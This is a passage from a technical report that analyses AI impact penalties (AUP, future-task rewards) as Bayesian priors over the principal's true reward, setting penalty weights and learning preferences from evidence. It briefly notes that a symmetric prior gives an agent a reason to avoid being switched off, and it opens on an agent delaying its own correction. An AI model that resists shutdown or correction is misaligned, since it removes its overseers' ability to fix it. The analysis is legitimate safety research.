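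Turner replied to such examples that, in the version of AUP he proposed for the real world, the auxiliary utilities score the agent's observations and actions, not states. This avoids the need for a model of molecules. But a record of observations and actions is also a description, and a symmetric prior over complete records has a surprising consequence.

Let the agent have 12 actions at every step: do nothing, switch one of the ten features, or strike the vase. The agent can still strike a broken vase, but this has no effect. If the record includes actions, an agent with 20 steps left has 12²⁰ possible histories ahead of it whether or not the vase is whole. Suppose the prior gives every complete history an independent reward from the same distribution. The best available history is then equally good on average in both cases, so breaking the vase does not reduce the reward the agent can expect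 to attain. Every action rules out eleven twelfths of the histories still possible, so none is more irreversible than another. The expected loss would be zero for every action, but AUP would penalize every action other than the no-op by the same amount on average.

Being switched off is an exception if it leaves the agent only one possible continuation, because it is then the only event that still reduces the agent's options. A symmetric prior over histories would therefore give a Bayesian agent a reason to stay on, but not to protect anything else.

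If the record leaves out actions, keeping the vase whole has value again. Striking a broken vase then produces the same record as doing nothing, so breaking the vase reduces the number of distinct state sequences the agent can still produce. With eleven steps left, an agent with a broken vase has exactly half as many as an agent with a whole one. If the prior picks one sequence at random as the goal, breaking the vase again loses half the value.

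### When a ranking of options has a prior behind it

Economists have studied the reverse problem of whether some uncertainty about future wants could produce a given ranking of option sets. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and a single item from it later. The standard example is a diner who picks a restaurant menu months before the meal. A diner who knows what they will want needs only that dish on the menu, so one who strictly prefers a menu of fish and steak to either dish alone is evidently unsure.

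Kreps needed three conditions. The ranking has to be consistent and cover all menus. A menu has to be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them must still bring no benefit after the menu has grown in other ways. Any ranking that meets these conditions fits the formula

$$V(x) = \sum_{s}\max_{b\in x} U(b,s)$$

where x is a menu, b an item on it and s a possible future taste. This is an average optimal value, up to a constant factor. The menu is the set of states the agent can reach, the tastes are candidate true rewards, and the sum treats them as equally likely.

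The theorem guarantees that a prior exists, but there may be many. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of a person who prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two sets of tastes explain this ranking equally well, even though every taste in the first set involves ties between dishes and no taste in the second does. The vase world has the same ambiguity. Both n/|S| and n/(n + 1) rise with n, so the goal-state prior and the independent uniform prior both rank option sets by the number of states they contain. Yet a goal-state principal is indifferent between all non-goal states, while a principal with independent rewards is practically never indifferent between states.

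Dekel and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menus, for example a coin flip between two dishes. A gamble also distinguishes the two priors in the vase world. Suppose the agent can either keep 1,024 states for certain or take a coin flip that leaves it with all 2,048 states or only one. Under the goal-state prior, the coin flip is worth very slightly more, at 0.5002 against 0.5. The certain option is worth much more under the uniform prior, at 0.999 against 0.750. Nehring (1999) studied choices of this kind, in which the option set depends on chance, and described the resulting preference as one for "more opportunities in expectation".

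Lotteries also let the theory handle distance and discounting. From a given starting state, a policy spends a discounted share of its time in each state. These shares add up to 1, so the policy amounts to a lottery over states, and the agent has a menu of such lotteries at each starting state. The attainable utility of a reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the expected reward of the best lottery on the menu. One section of Turner's thesis uses the same visit distributions to measure an agent's options.

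In a corrigendum to the 2001 paper, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) stated exactly when a ranking of these menus comes from averaging over possible tastes with positive weights. It has to meet five conditions:

1. It ranks all menus consistently.
2. A slight change to a menu does not reverse a strict preference.
3. It prefers at least one menu to another.
4. If one menu is better than another, mixing both with a third menu in the same proportions leaves it better. This is the independence condition.
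5. Adding options never makes a menu worse. This is monotonicity.

All of these penalties easily meet the first three conditions, but they differ on the other two. For a penalty that uses a baseline, we apply the test by holding the baseline fixed and varying what the agent could do after its action.

| Penalty | Monotonicity | Independence | Prior that produces the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
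| Basic future-task reward, or signed expected loss | Yes | Yes | Its own tasks or rewards, with their weights |
| Decreases only | Yes | No | In a deterministic world, wants that stop at the default level |
| AUP | No | No | None |

The decreases-only penalty fails independence because it gives no credit for doing better than the baseline. If the baseline value of a task is 0.81, two menus on which the task is worth 0.9 and 0.81 tie. Mixing each equally with a menu on which the task is worth nothing breaks the tie, because the values become 0.45 and 0.405. The penalty meets Kreps's weaker conditions, and in a deterministic world a prior fits it exactly. Under that prior, the principal must be fully satisfied by any want once the agent achieves as much as it could have by default, and gain nothing from anything beyond that. The future-task reward's baseline filter required the same odd preference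 under discounting.

AUP fails monotonicity because it ranks an action that only adds useful options below the no-op. The earlier attempt to match AUP considered only priors over the auxiliary rewards, but a prior over other rewards can't reproduce this ranking either, because adding options never reduces the attainable utility of any reward.

Dekel and colleagues also allowed negative weights, for people who prefer to restrict their own options, such as a dieter who favours a menu without dessert. AUP still does not fit, because under the independence condition each possible taste leads to a desire for either more options or fewer, never both. An AUP agent wants more ability on an auxiliary reward while that ability is below the no-op level and less once it is above. AUP does fit their broadest class of rankings, which also includes a person who judges each menu by the worst utility it could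 yield. An agent in that class considers a definite set of possible tastes but may combine them in ways that no probabilities can explain.

The theorems assume a ranking of every conceivable menu, but a single environment offers at most one menu per state. Many priors would therefore fit the behaviour of an agent observed in only one environment, even if its penalty fails the conditions in general.

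### How likely a want is and how strong it is

Even a penalty that meets all five conditions does not reveal the probabilities in its prior. The penalty depends only on the product of a want's probability and its strength, so a probability of one half that flowers are worth 10 has the same effect as a probability of one tenth that they are worth 50. Dekel and colleagues wrote that rescaling the utilities changes the probabilities, "so the probabilities are meaningless".

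AUP's equal weights of 1/n therefore represent equal probabilities in the designer's prior only if a reward of 1 stands for the same strength of want in each of the n auxiliary rewards. Stretching one auxiliary reward's range from 0–1 to 0–2 has the same effect on the penalty as including that reward twice. The future-task reward gives 1 for every completed task, so a uniform F could describe tasks that are equally likely and equally important, or rare tasks that matter a lot alongside common ones that hardly matter.

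Dekel and colleagues sketched a remedy. Suppose a diner is unsure what they will want to eat but knows exactly how much they will value money, so money provides a common scale. Once they know their taste, they can choose between flowers and 5 units of money. If flowers are worth 10 half of the time and nothing otherwise, the choice is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If flowers are worth 50 one tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, it is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. Flowers alone are worth 5 in both cases, so the two cases differ in value only when the diner can take the money instead.

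In the room, a quick crossing could serve the same purpose as money, provided that the principal values it equally whatever else they want. How much the principal wants flowers then determines how long a delay the agent would accept to supply them, and the probability of that want determines how often it would accept a delay.

*Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) observed that existing models could not tell tastes from beliefs, and let the choice of menu depend on outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) has a formula of this type, in which events change how likely each taste is but not the tastes themselves. If news of a dinner party makes an agent more protective of the vase, the change must come from its beliefs. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) showed that choices over time can identify both the beliefs about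 future tastes and the discount factor. The penalties provide no such evidence, because their auxiliary rewards and task probabilities stay the same regardless of what the agent observes.

### Can the prior leave human values out?

Part of the appeal of both penalties is the hope that a designer could use them without first working out what people value. Rohin Shah has argued against this hope, claiming that an impact measure cannot be objective (independent of human values), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (leaving the agent able to do something worthwhile) all at once. Any two of these are easy to achieve together. For example, a penalty large enough to deter every action except doing nothing is objective and safe, but it makes the agent useless. Shah said that he had not proved the claim, and he used it mainly as a challenge that any new proposal ought to answer.

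Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a bucket of water beside a swimming pool, which an agent taking the shortest path will knock in. The spill is a real loss if the bucket holds some special water, but nobody minds if the water is ordinary. The two spills have nearly the same physical effect and take nearly the same options away from the agent, so telling them apart requires information about what people want. A symmetric prior gives both spills the same penalty, which is too high for ordinary water or too low for special water.

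Krakovna said on AXRP that she largely agreed with Shah, though she was less sure about the bucket example. She thought that a measure both value-agnostic and useful was probably impossible, and not especially important to have. Preferences could come in through the representation of the world, the weights on the options, or both. In terms of priors, the representation determines whether shards and dust count as features, and the weights set F.

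If a designer has to learn human preferences anyway, the penalty may save little work over learning the whole true reward. Krakovna was uncertain about this, but suggested that a separate low-impact term could make the learned reward easier to interpret. Some of the information about preferences might also be easy to get, for example from the state people keep the room in.

The feature prior treats the principal as equally likely to want the vase broken or whole. That is implausible for somebody who keeps a vase, but the mistake is small, because if the principal certainly wants it whole, the loss from breaking it is 1 instead of ½. An agent can also protect the vase without knowing which the principal prefers, since an intact vase can still be broken later. Including dust among the features is a much larger mistake, because each irrelevant feature adds as much to the penalty as the vase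 does. A designer therefore has to know which things people care about, but can know fairly little about what they want done with them. This conclusion assumes that the principal's wants add up feature by feature. Turner and colleagues pointed out that AUP does not make this assumption.

Turner defends random auxiliary rewards by arguing that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues gave everyday examples: reading a paper leaves less time for woodworking, and going on a hike means it takes longer to get to the airport. In his thesis, Turner proved that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. Turner and colleagues also cited their experiments, in which five random auxiliary rewards were enough.

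In the vase world, attainable utilities do move together, since breaking the vase lowers each one or leaves it unchanged. Very few auxiliary rewards are needed to detect a loss. The best state for a random reward has an intact vase half of the time, so the chance that breaking the vase lowers none of the attainable utilities for five such rewards is 1 in 32. Measuring the loss is much harder. The average loss estimated from those five rewards is 0.0005, and they would respond in the same way to either bucket.

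Turner regarded such cases as beside the point. He wanted AUP to produce an agent that does not take over people's power to shape their own future, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. The independent uniform prior suits that aim better than it suits protecting vases, since it penalizes the first breakage very little and the loss of nearly every option 683 times as much. A designer who wants to protect the vase itself has to include vases in the prior.

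## Setting the weight and reconciling the prior with the stated reward

A prior over true rewards has to be consistent with the stated reward, and the distribution of AUP's random auxiliary rewards is not. In the delayed specification game, the agent collects the mean reward under the prior until the principal reveals the true reward, so the stated reward would have to equal that mean. AUP draws each state's auxiliary reward uniformly between 0 and 1, so the mean is 0.5 in every state and can't match a stated reward for crossing the room.

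Only POWER at the reveal then matters, by Proposition 2.8 of Turner and colleagues. They point out that this covers any prior that draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The result also holds when γ is 1, because a finite wait then has no weight relative to the endless period after it. A Bayesian agent whose whole prior consisted of AUP's random rewards would therefore ignore the stated reward, as would an agent with a uniform prior over goal states.

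### Three ways to keep the stated reward

The simplest repair is to treat the random rewards as later tasks. The principal wants the stated reward now and will want something else afterwards, so the stated reward replaces the mean and the derivation holds. As with the future-task reward, the drawback is that the agent is no longer uncertain about what the principal wants now, and damage matters only if it interferes with a later task.

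Another repair is to centre the prior on the stated reward by making each candidate true reward the stated reward plus zero-mean random noise. The auxiliary rewards must be these sums, not the noise alone, because the agent will have to pursue both parts at once after the true reward is revealed.

The flower example already used a centred prior. The principal certainly wanted the agent to get across, and flowers were worth 0.1 or −0.1 per step with equal odds. The amount of noise can express how wrong the stated reward may be. With a reveal chance p of 0.1 per step, the agent takes the detour if the flowers' value is more than 0.072 per step in either direction, and otherwise breaks the vase.

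A centred prior suits the kind of mistake that causes side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify, since the task is why they built the agent. The other part is more likely to be wrong because it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. In the room example, the designer correctly rewards crossing but leaves the vase out of the reward.

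AUP could not use these sums as its auxiliary rewards, though. Each sum includes the stated reward, so each step towards the far side would tend to raise every attainable utility. Because AUP penalizes increases as well as decreases, it would penalize the agent for making progress on its task.

The third repair is a mixture, in which the stated reward is either right or irrelevant. This models designers' mistakes more crudely, but it gives the penalty weight a simple meaning.

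### Odds of a correction times odds of an error

Suppose the stated reward R_env is the true reward with probability 1 − q. With probability q, the true reward is a random draw from a distribution with the same mean c in every state. (The mixture calculation and the conversions that follow it come from no source.) Write V\*_env for the attainable utility of the stated reward and V\*_rand for the average attainable utility of the random rewards. The mean reward is (1 − q)R_env + qc, and the average optimal value is (1 − q)V\*_env + qV\*_rand. Putting both into R′, the reward that solves the game, gives

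$$R' = (1-p)\big[(1-q)R_{\text{env}} + qc\big] + p\big[(1-q)V^*_{\text{env}} + qV^*_{\text{rand}}\big]$$

The term with c is the same in every state, so it can go. Dividing the rest by (1 − p)(1 − q) leaves

$$R_{\text{env}} \;+\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,V^*_{\text{env}} \;+\; \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\,V^*_{\text{rand}}$$

with (1 − p)γ as the discount factor, as before. The weight on the random rewards is the odds of a correction at any one step, multiplied by the odds that the stated reward is wrong.

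This combines two partial accounts of λ. In Proposition 3.3 the weight is p/(1 − p), which depends only on when the correction comes. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues loosely described λ as the designer's belief about how far the stated reward may be wrong, regardless of timing. Under the mixture, the weight depends on both, so it should be zero if the designer is sure of the stated reward, however often they check on the agent, and also if they have serious doubts but will never return to correct the agent.

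The middle term, with V\*_env, has no counterpart in AUP. It covers the case where the principal only confirms the stated reward and the agent goes on collecting it. The discount factor (1 − p)γ covers only reward collected before the reveal, so without this term the agent would undervalue the stated task. In the room with p = 0.1, the agent loses 0.154 of stated reward by taking the detour. Without the middle term, the calculated loss is only 0.119, and the agent takes the detour too readily.

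To see how p and q trade off, suppose the principal either wants the agent to get across, as stated, or cares only about flowers and is equally likely to love or hate them. The rewards per step are the same as before. The agent takes the detour when the expected benefit of keeping the vase exceeds the expected loss from crossing more slowly.

| Chance p of a reveal per step | Chance q of an error above which the agent takes the detour | Product of the two odds |
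|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.201 |

If the principal is unlikely to return soon, the agent protects the vase only when it thinks the stated reward is probably wrong. The product of the odds differs from row to row because raising p also lowers the discount factor, which leaves the agent less time to benefit from the last term. Two designers can therefore arrive at the same product and still want different behaviour, so a single number λ can't fully represent both beliefs.

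The centred prior gives the same answer in this room. With p at 0.1, the detour is better once the odds of an error exceed 0.72, or, for a principal who certainly wants both, once the flowers matter more than 0.72 times as much as being across. The centred prior and the mixture agree here because arranging flowers never interferes with crossing. Where the extra wants conflict with the stated task, an agent with a centred prior can't fully satisfy both, so its options are worth less than the mixture formula suggests.

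### What the published weights imply

If λ or β expresses beliefs, we should be able to infer those beliefs from the published settings. For AUP, this requires the signed version of the penalty, in which gains offset losses, and a no-op that leaves the state unchanged. An agent with this penalty then maximizes the stated reward plus λ(1 − γ) times the average optimal value at every step. The factor 1 − γ appears because AUP penalizes a loss once, when it happens, while the game's expected loss recurs at every step until the reveal.

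In the 2022 gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and γ to 0.996, and averaged over 20 random auxiliary rewards. They also multiplied the stated reward by 1 − γ, because the agent could collect reward at every step by staying on the goal, and the total would otherwise have outweighed the penalty. Both terms therefore have the factor 1 − γ, which cancels, so the weight on the average optimal value relative to the stated reward is 0.01.

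For the future-task reward, the weight before the task ends is β(1 − γ). Krakovna and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the agents that computed attainable utilities exactly and to 0.95 for those that estimated them with a neural network. They tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000. The table converts some of these settings in two ways. One treats later wants as equal in importance to the current task and solves for the wait. The other fixes the mean wait at 101 steps and solves for the importance of later wants.

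| Setting | Relative weight | Mean wait, if stakes are equal | Importance of later wants, if the mean wait is 101 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, λ = 0.01, stated reward times 1 − γ | 0.01 | 101 steps | 1 |
| AUP, λ = 0.01, stated reward unchanged | 0.00004 | 25,001 steps | 0.004 |
| Future tasks, γ = 0.99, β = 1 | 0.01 | 101 steps | 1 |
| Future tasks, γ = 0.99, β = 10 | 0.1 | 11 steps | 10 |
| Future tasks, γ = 0.99, β = 100 | 1 | 2 steps | 100 |
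| Future tasks, γ = 0.99, β = 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 steps | 1,000 |

The first two rows have the same λ, but one implies a wait 250 times as long as the other. We can't infer beliefs from a value of λ unless we also know the units of the stated reward.

Taken at face value, the 2022 setting of λ = 0.01 describes an agent that expects the true reward after about 100 steps. But the episodes lasted only 20 steps, and the test revealed the true reward at step 10. A mean wait of 10 steps would require a λ of 0.11, which is 11 times as large. Under the mixture, a λ of 0.01 is consistent with a mean wait of 10 steps if the designer sees about an 8% chance that the stated reward is wrong. That belief is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't depend on it, and other pairs of p and q fit equally well.

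The conversion is also only approximate. In the game, the discount factor before the reveal is 1 − p times the one after it. A weight of 0.01 and a factor of 0.996 before the reveal would require a factor of 1.006 after it, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. The closest game has a factor of 0.986 before the reveal, so its agent is noticeably less patient than the one in the experiment.

The same λ can also look too low or too high depending on how the agent treats the end of an episode. The calculation assumes that the agent plans as if the run never stopped. If it instead counts only the 20 steps, the signed changes mostly add up to its ability in the final state, and that ability has 2.5 times the weight it would have in a game where the principal was certain to reveal the true reward at step 20.

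For the future-task reward with equal stakes, the game requires a β of 1/γ, which is 1.01 when γ is 0.99 and 1.05 when γ is 0.95. The closest value that Krakovna and colleagues tried was 1, but they chose the largest β that still let the agent earn the full reward for its current task, or at least 90% of it for agents with a neural network.

That rule measures how much the current task conflicts with later ones, which is a fact about the environment. In the room there is no conflict, because the far side is also the best place to wait for the next task, so the agent crosses at any β. The rule would set β to 1,000, as if the principal cared a thousand times more about the next task than about this one. If a task used up something that later tasks needed, the rule could set a much smaller β for the same principal.

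### Dividing by total ability

In the 2019 version of AUP, λ had a different meaning again, because Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility after a no-op. This removed the auxiliary rewards' units from the penalty, but λ still depended on the units of the stated reward. They proved that if a designer multiplies the stated reward by a positive number, multiplying λ by the same number keeps the agent's best policy the same.

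The division makes λ easier to interpret in the gridworlds. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all its ability to earn auxiliary reward, and the penalty divided by the total was exactly 1. The reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

No fixed prior gives this result. Under a prior, the penalty for ending everything is the whole average optimal value, which is large in a world with much left to do and small in an empty one. The divided penalty for ending everything is the same in both worlds. For losing one unit of total ability, the divided penalty is λ/10 when the agent has 10 units and λ/2 when it has 2. In the game, the penalty per unit depends on the chance of a correction and the chance of an error, and both stay the same wherever the agent is. The divided penalty would follow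 only if the agent believed that a correction becomes more likely, or the stated reward more doubtful, as its abilities shrink.

The division effectively replaces the average optimal value with its logarithm, because a small change in total ability, divided by the total, is close to the change in the total's logarithm. If gains offset losses, the agent therefore approximately maximizes the stated reward plus λ(1 − γ) times the logarithm of its average optimal value. (This approximation is not taken from a source.) The logarithm of an average is not an average over candidate rewards, so it violates the independence condition that any prior has to meet.

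Even so, the logarithm can improve on the prior. In the world with a vase and ten other features, the goal-state prior gave each new breakage half the penalty of the one before. Each breakage halves the agent's total ability, so the divided penalty is λ/2 every time, which is closer to what an owner would want. The division hardly changes anything for AUP's own random rewards, because with uniform rewards the average barely moves until few states are left.

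A designer who wants to remove the units and keep the prior could divide by the agent's total ability in the starting state instead. That number is the same for every policy, so it only rescales λ. Turner and colleagues left out the division in the 2022 formula.

### Choosing a weight in practice

A designer who accepts the Bayesian reading can calculate the weight before the agent acts. If they expect to check on the agent every 50 steps on average and see a 10% chance that the stated reward is wrong, the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these gives a relative weight of 0.0023. At a γ of 0.996, this corresponds to a λ of 0.57 in the undivided, signed version of AUP with an unscaled stated reward. If the wants the designer forgot to state would matter ten times as much as the task, as they might when a delivery robot can wreck expensive equipment, λ would be ten times as large.

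That last factor is the hardest to supply because the stated and auxiliary rewards must be in comparable units. If the stated reward for crossing were 100 instead of 1, the shortcut would gain the agent 15.4 instead of 0.154, and a λ chosen for the old units would no longer protect the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, dealt with part of this problem for an early form of the weighted penalty, U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the impact and μ the weight. They wanted u to have an upper limit that is not too difficult to approach, and R to have no upper limit, so that the AI would not accept a huge impact for a huge gain.

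The alternative is to tune the weight by watching what the agent does. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the same procedure, starting from a weight so high that the agent does essentially nothing, and notes that the method assumes a smooth transition with a middle range where the agent is both safe and effective.

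In the original room, the AUP agent does nothing when λ is above 4.9, takes the safe detour when λ is between 0.56 and 4.9, and breaks the vase when λ is below 0.56. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in small steps will therefore see the agent take the detour first.

With a small change to the room, the agent never takes the detour at any λ. Suppose every move also disturbs something unimportant, which adds 0.12 to that step's penalty. The detour takes four moves and the shortcut two, so the disturbance adds more to the detour's penalty. The agent now stands still until λ falls to about 1.27, then takes the shortcut over the vase, so the designer discovers the problem only when the vase breaks. Lindner and colleagues expect this kind of failure in environments where ordinary actions such as moving have large and chaotic effects. At most values of λ the agent does nothing,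 and at low ones it may cause harm, because the penalty counts chaotic change the same way as harm.

In the larger environment SafeLife, Turner and colleagues instead raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The agent first learned its task and then learned to do it with fewer side effects. If the penalty was too large, the agent had no time to adapt and settled on doing nothing. Here λ was a training aid rather than an expression of belief, since there is no reason to think the principal became a hundred times more likely to correct the agent during training.

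Both kinds of tuning leave the designer with a weight but no estimate of how much harm it allows. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from the amount of harm instead. Their penalty adds up absolute differences from a baseline action, as AUP's does, but each auxiliary reward may be replaced by any score, such as a smaller model's rating of the action. The designer names a target rate of harm α, and after every decision the system updates the weight:

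$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ_t, between 0 and 1, is the harm done by the last action, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095, and 19 harmless actions return it to its earlier value. This method omits AUP's division by total ability because the update adjusts the scale anyway.

They prove that the average harm over the first t + 1 decisions is at most

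$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the baseline action in every state. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 1, the limit is 0.16 after 100 decisions and 0.061 after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. If up to D further decisions pass before a harm comes to light, the limit rises by D/(t + 1).

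The guarantee depends on three main assumptions: the baseline action never does harm, every other action has a penalty above zero, and the system observes the harm from each action. The third is demanding for side effects because somebody has to recognize the damage each time, while AUP and the future-task reward were meant to spare designers from listing what an agent might damage. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that labels of harm are often scarce or unreliable, and that a method for controlling a long-run rate is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that breaks an irreplaceable vase on its first move and then behaves well for 999 decisions has a harm rate of 0.1%, far below a target of 5%.

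A calibrated weight λ does not express the odds of a correction or an error either. The update rule changes only λ, so breaking a vase makes the agent more cautious about everything the scores measure. A Bayesian agent that learned it had done harm would instead revise its prior, and might protect vases in particular while worrying less about lamps. During a long stretch without harm, λ keeps falling even if the agent learns nothing new about what the principal wants.

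Calibration also can't make up for auxiliary rewards that hardly respond to the harm. Overman and Bayati show that if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ, and no action raises the agent's own score more than B above the baseline, a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent all harm. In the vase world, a patient agent's loss from breaking the vase was 0.5 under the goal-state prior and 0.0005 under independent uniform rewards, so the second prior could need a weight a thousand times as large. When the agent had only one change left to make, the AUP penalty was 0.073 for breaking the vase and 0.067 for flipping the lamp. Any weight that stops the agent from breaking the vase for some gain will therefore also stop it from flipping the lamp, unless flipping the lamp gains it at least 92% as much.

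## Checking the hidden assumptions: learning, correction and whose abilities count

Both penalties keep their auxiliary rewards or task probabilities fixed, whatever the agent observes. But even before it crosses the room, the agent has evidence about what the principal wants, both from the reward the principal wrote and from the vase still being whole.

Suppose the principal, Alice, either wants the vase whole, which is worth 1 to her in total, or doesn't mind what happens to it. (The calculations in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.) Before seeing any evidence, the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to her wanting it whole. The expected loss from breaking the vase is then 0.1, which is less than the 0.154 gained by taking the shortcut, so the agent breaks it.

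### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as an observation about the true one. A designer writes a reward with some training environment in mind and tends to choose one that makes the agent behave well there. They model this tendency as

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(b\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\tilde w, M\big]\Big)$$

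M is the training environment, w̃ lists the weights in the stated reward, and w lists the weights in the true reward. ξ is a path through the environment, and φ(ξ) counts its features, such as squares of grass crossed or vases broken. The expectation is the true reward that the designer would get in M from an agent that follows w̃. b measures the designer's skill. She picks a reward at random when b = 0 and almost always picks the best one when b is large.

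Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over true rewards given the stated one. The calculation needs a normalizing constant that covers every reward the designer could have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate the constant, either by using a sample of possible rewards or by treating the stated reward as b demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

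Suppose Alice wrote the reward "cross the room" when she could have written "cross the room without breaking the vase". If she was picturing an empty room, both rewards would lead to the same walk there, so she was equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of vases. Her not mentioning the vase is then no evidence about whether she cares about it, and the expected loss stays at 0.1.

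If Alice was picturing a room with a vase in the way, leaving the vase out of the reward is strong evidence that she doesn't mind it breaking. With b = 5, she would write the careless reward 1.4% of the time if she wanted the vase whole and 68% of the time if she didn't mind. The expected loss drops from 0.1 to 0.002.

The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer pictures maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The test maps are 5% lava. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour in training, so the agent's distribution over that weight stays wide. Agents that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than agents that took the stated reward literally. This held when the agents saw 50 raw numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, but all the methods struggled when the designer's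 reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains.

An agent that maximizes expected reward uses only the mean of the distribution, so the wide distribution alone did not produce this caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent draw a sample of weights and plan for the worst of them, separately at each step, as an AUP agent does.

Planning for the worst also requires a reference point. Suppose the agent counts a whole vase as worth either 1 or 0. In the worst case a whole vase is worth nothing, so the agent compares 0.81 for the shortcut with 0.656 for the detour and takes the shortcut. If it instead counts a broken vase as worth either −1 or 0, which describes the same two Alices, the worst case for the shortcut is −0.19 and the agent takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the typical features of the training environment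 worked best. An agent that plans this way avoids anything unfamiliar, including, they note, a giant pot of gold.

The delayed specification game needs no adversary, and the distribution from inverse reward design could serve as its prior $\mathcal{D}$. The chance q that the stated reward is wrong would then vary by object, being higher for things absent from the designer's tests than for those included. A single penalty weight λ can't express this variation, because it applies equally to everything the auxiliary rewards measure.

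### The room as evidence

A vase that has survived for years in a busy room probably has someone looking after it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an inference method on this idea. Alice has been acting in the environment for T steps before the robot arrives, and the robot sees only the state she left behind, s₀. For each candidate reward θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

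$$p(s_0\mid\theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

To calculate the probability of a history, Shah and colleagues assume that Alice usually picks the better action but chooses almost at random when two actions are about equally good. The method uses a Gaussian prior over the reward weights, finds the reward that best explains s₀, and adds it to the stated reward. In a room with a vase, the robot inferred that broken vases were bad and walked around the vase to reach a door, although the stated reward depended only on the door.

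The same kind of model applies to the room. Suppose Alice has to cross it herself and judges each crossing separately, with the values used for the agent. She goes round the vase on 70% of crossings if she wants it whole, and on 46% if she doesn't mind about it, since the two routes are then nearly equally good. Each crossing that leaves the vase whole therefore multiplies the odds that she wants it whole by about 1.52.

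| Evidence | Expected loss from breaking the vase | Agent's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Shortcut |
| Stated reward omits the vase, and Alice pictured an empty room | 0.10 | Shortcut |
| Stated reward omits the vase, and Alice pictured one in the way | 0.002 | Shortcut |
| Vase whole after 5 crossings by Alice | 0.47 | Detour |
| Vase whole after 10 crossings by Alice | 0.88 | Detour |
| Vase whole, but never in Alice's way | 0.10 | Shortcut |

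An AUP agent with fixed auxiliary rewards would have the same penalty for breaking the vase in all six cases.

This kind of evidence also helps with the dust that overwhelmed the feature prior. If Alice disturbs the dust each time she walks through, she presumably doesn't mind it moving. Shah and colleagues tested something similar with a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Their method put no weight on the train's position, because it did not help to explain the state of the room. When the robot was instead penalized for every changed feature, it broke the train at once to keep it in the same place.

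In another environment, the train needed a new battery every ten steps. The robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery although the stated reward depended only on a door. With relative reachability, using a battery counted as a loss, so the robot did not deliver the remaining one and the train stopped.

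Shah and colleagues report a failure that corresponds to the last row of the table. When the vase was far from Alice's path and the robot knew exactly where she had started, the method gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot walked over the vase. The impact penalties in the comparison avoided the vase because they ignore what Alice did. Replacing the known starting point with a uniform distribution fixed the problem, because the robot then considered histories in which she could have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but nobody's actions put it there, so the method would not infer that people want it.

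Later work extended the idea. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the initial state as a choice people have made, which puts it in the same framework as other kinds of human feedback. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that people have been avoiding it. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained models to simulate human behaviour backwards in time from the observed state, and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

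An agent that has used this evidence before it starts can still use the formula for R′, with the updated distribution as its prior. The formula no longer works if the agent can keep learning while it waits, because the best action then depends on what the agent believes as well as on the state. Such an agent could also ask Alice about the vase, an action that the delayed specification game doesn't include. After Alice has crossed five times, the agent still takes the detour, although it assigns a probability of 0.53 to her not minding about the vase. If she doesn't mind, asking would save the agent 0.154, so an answer is worth about 0.08 on average.

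### A correction that the agent can delay

The game also assumes that nothing the agent does can change when the correction comes.

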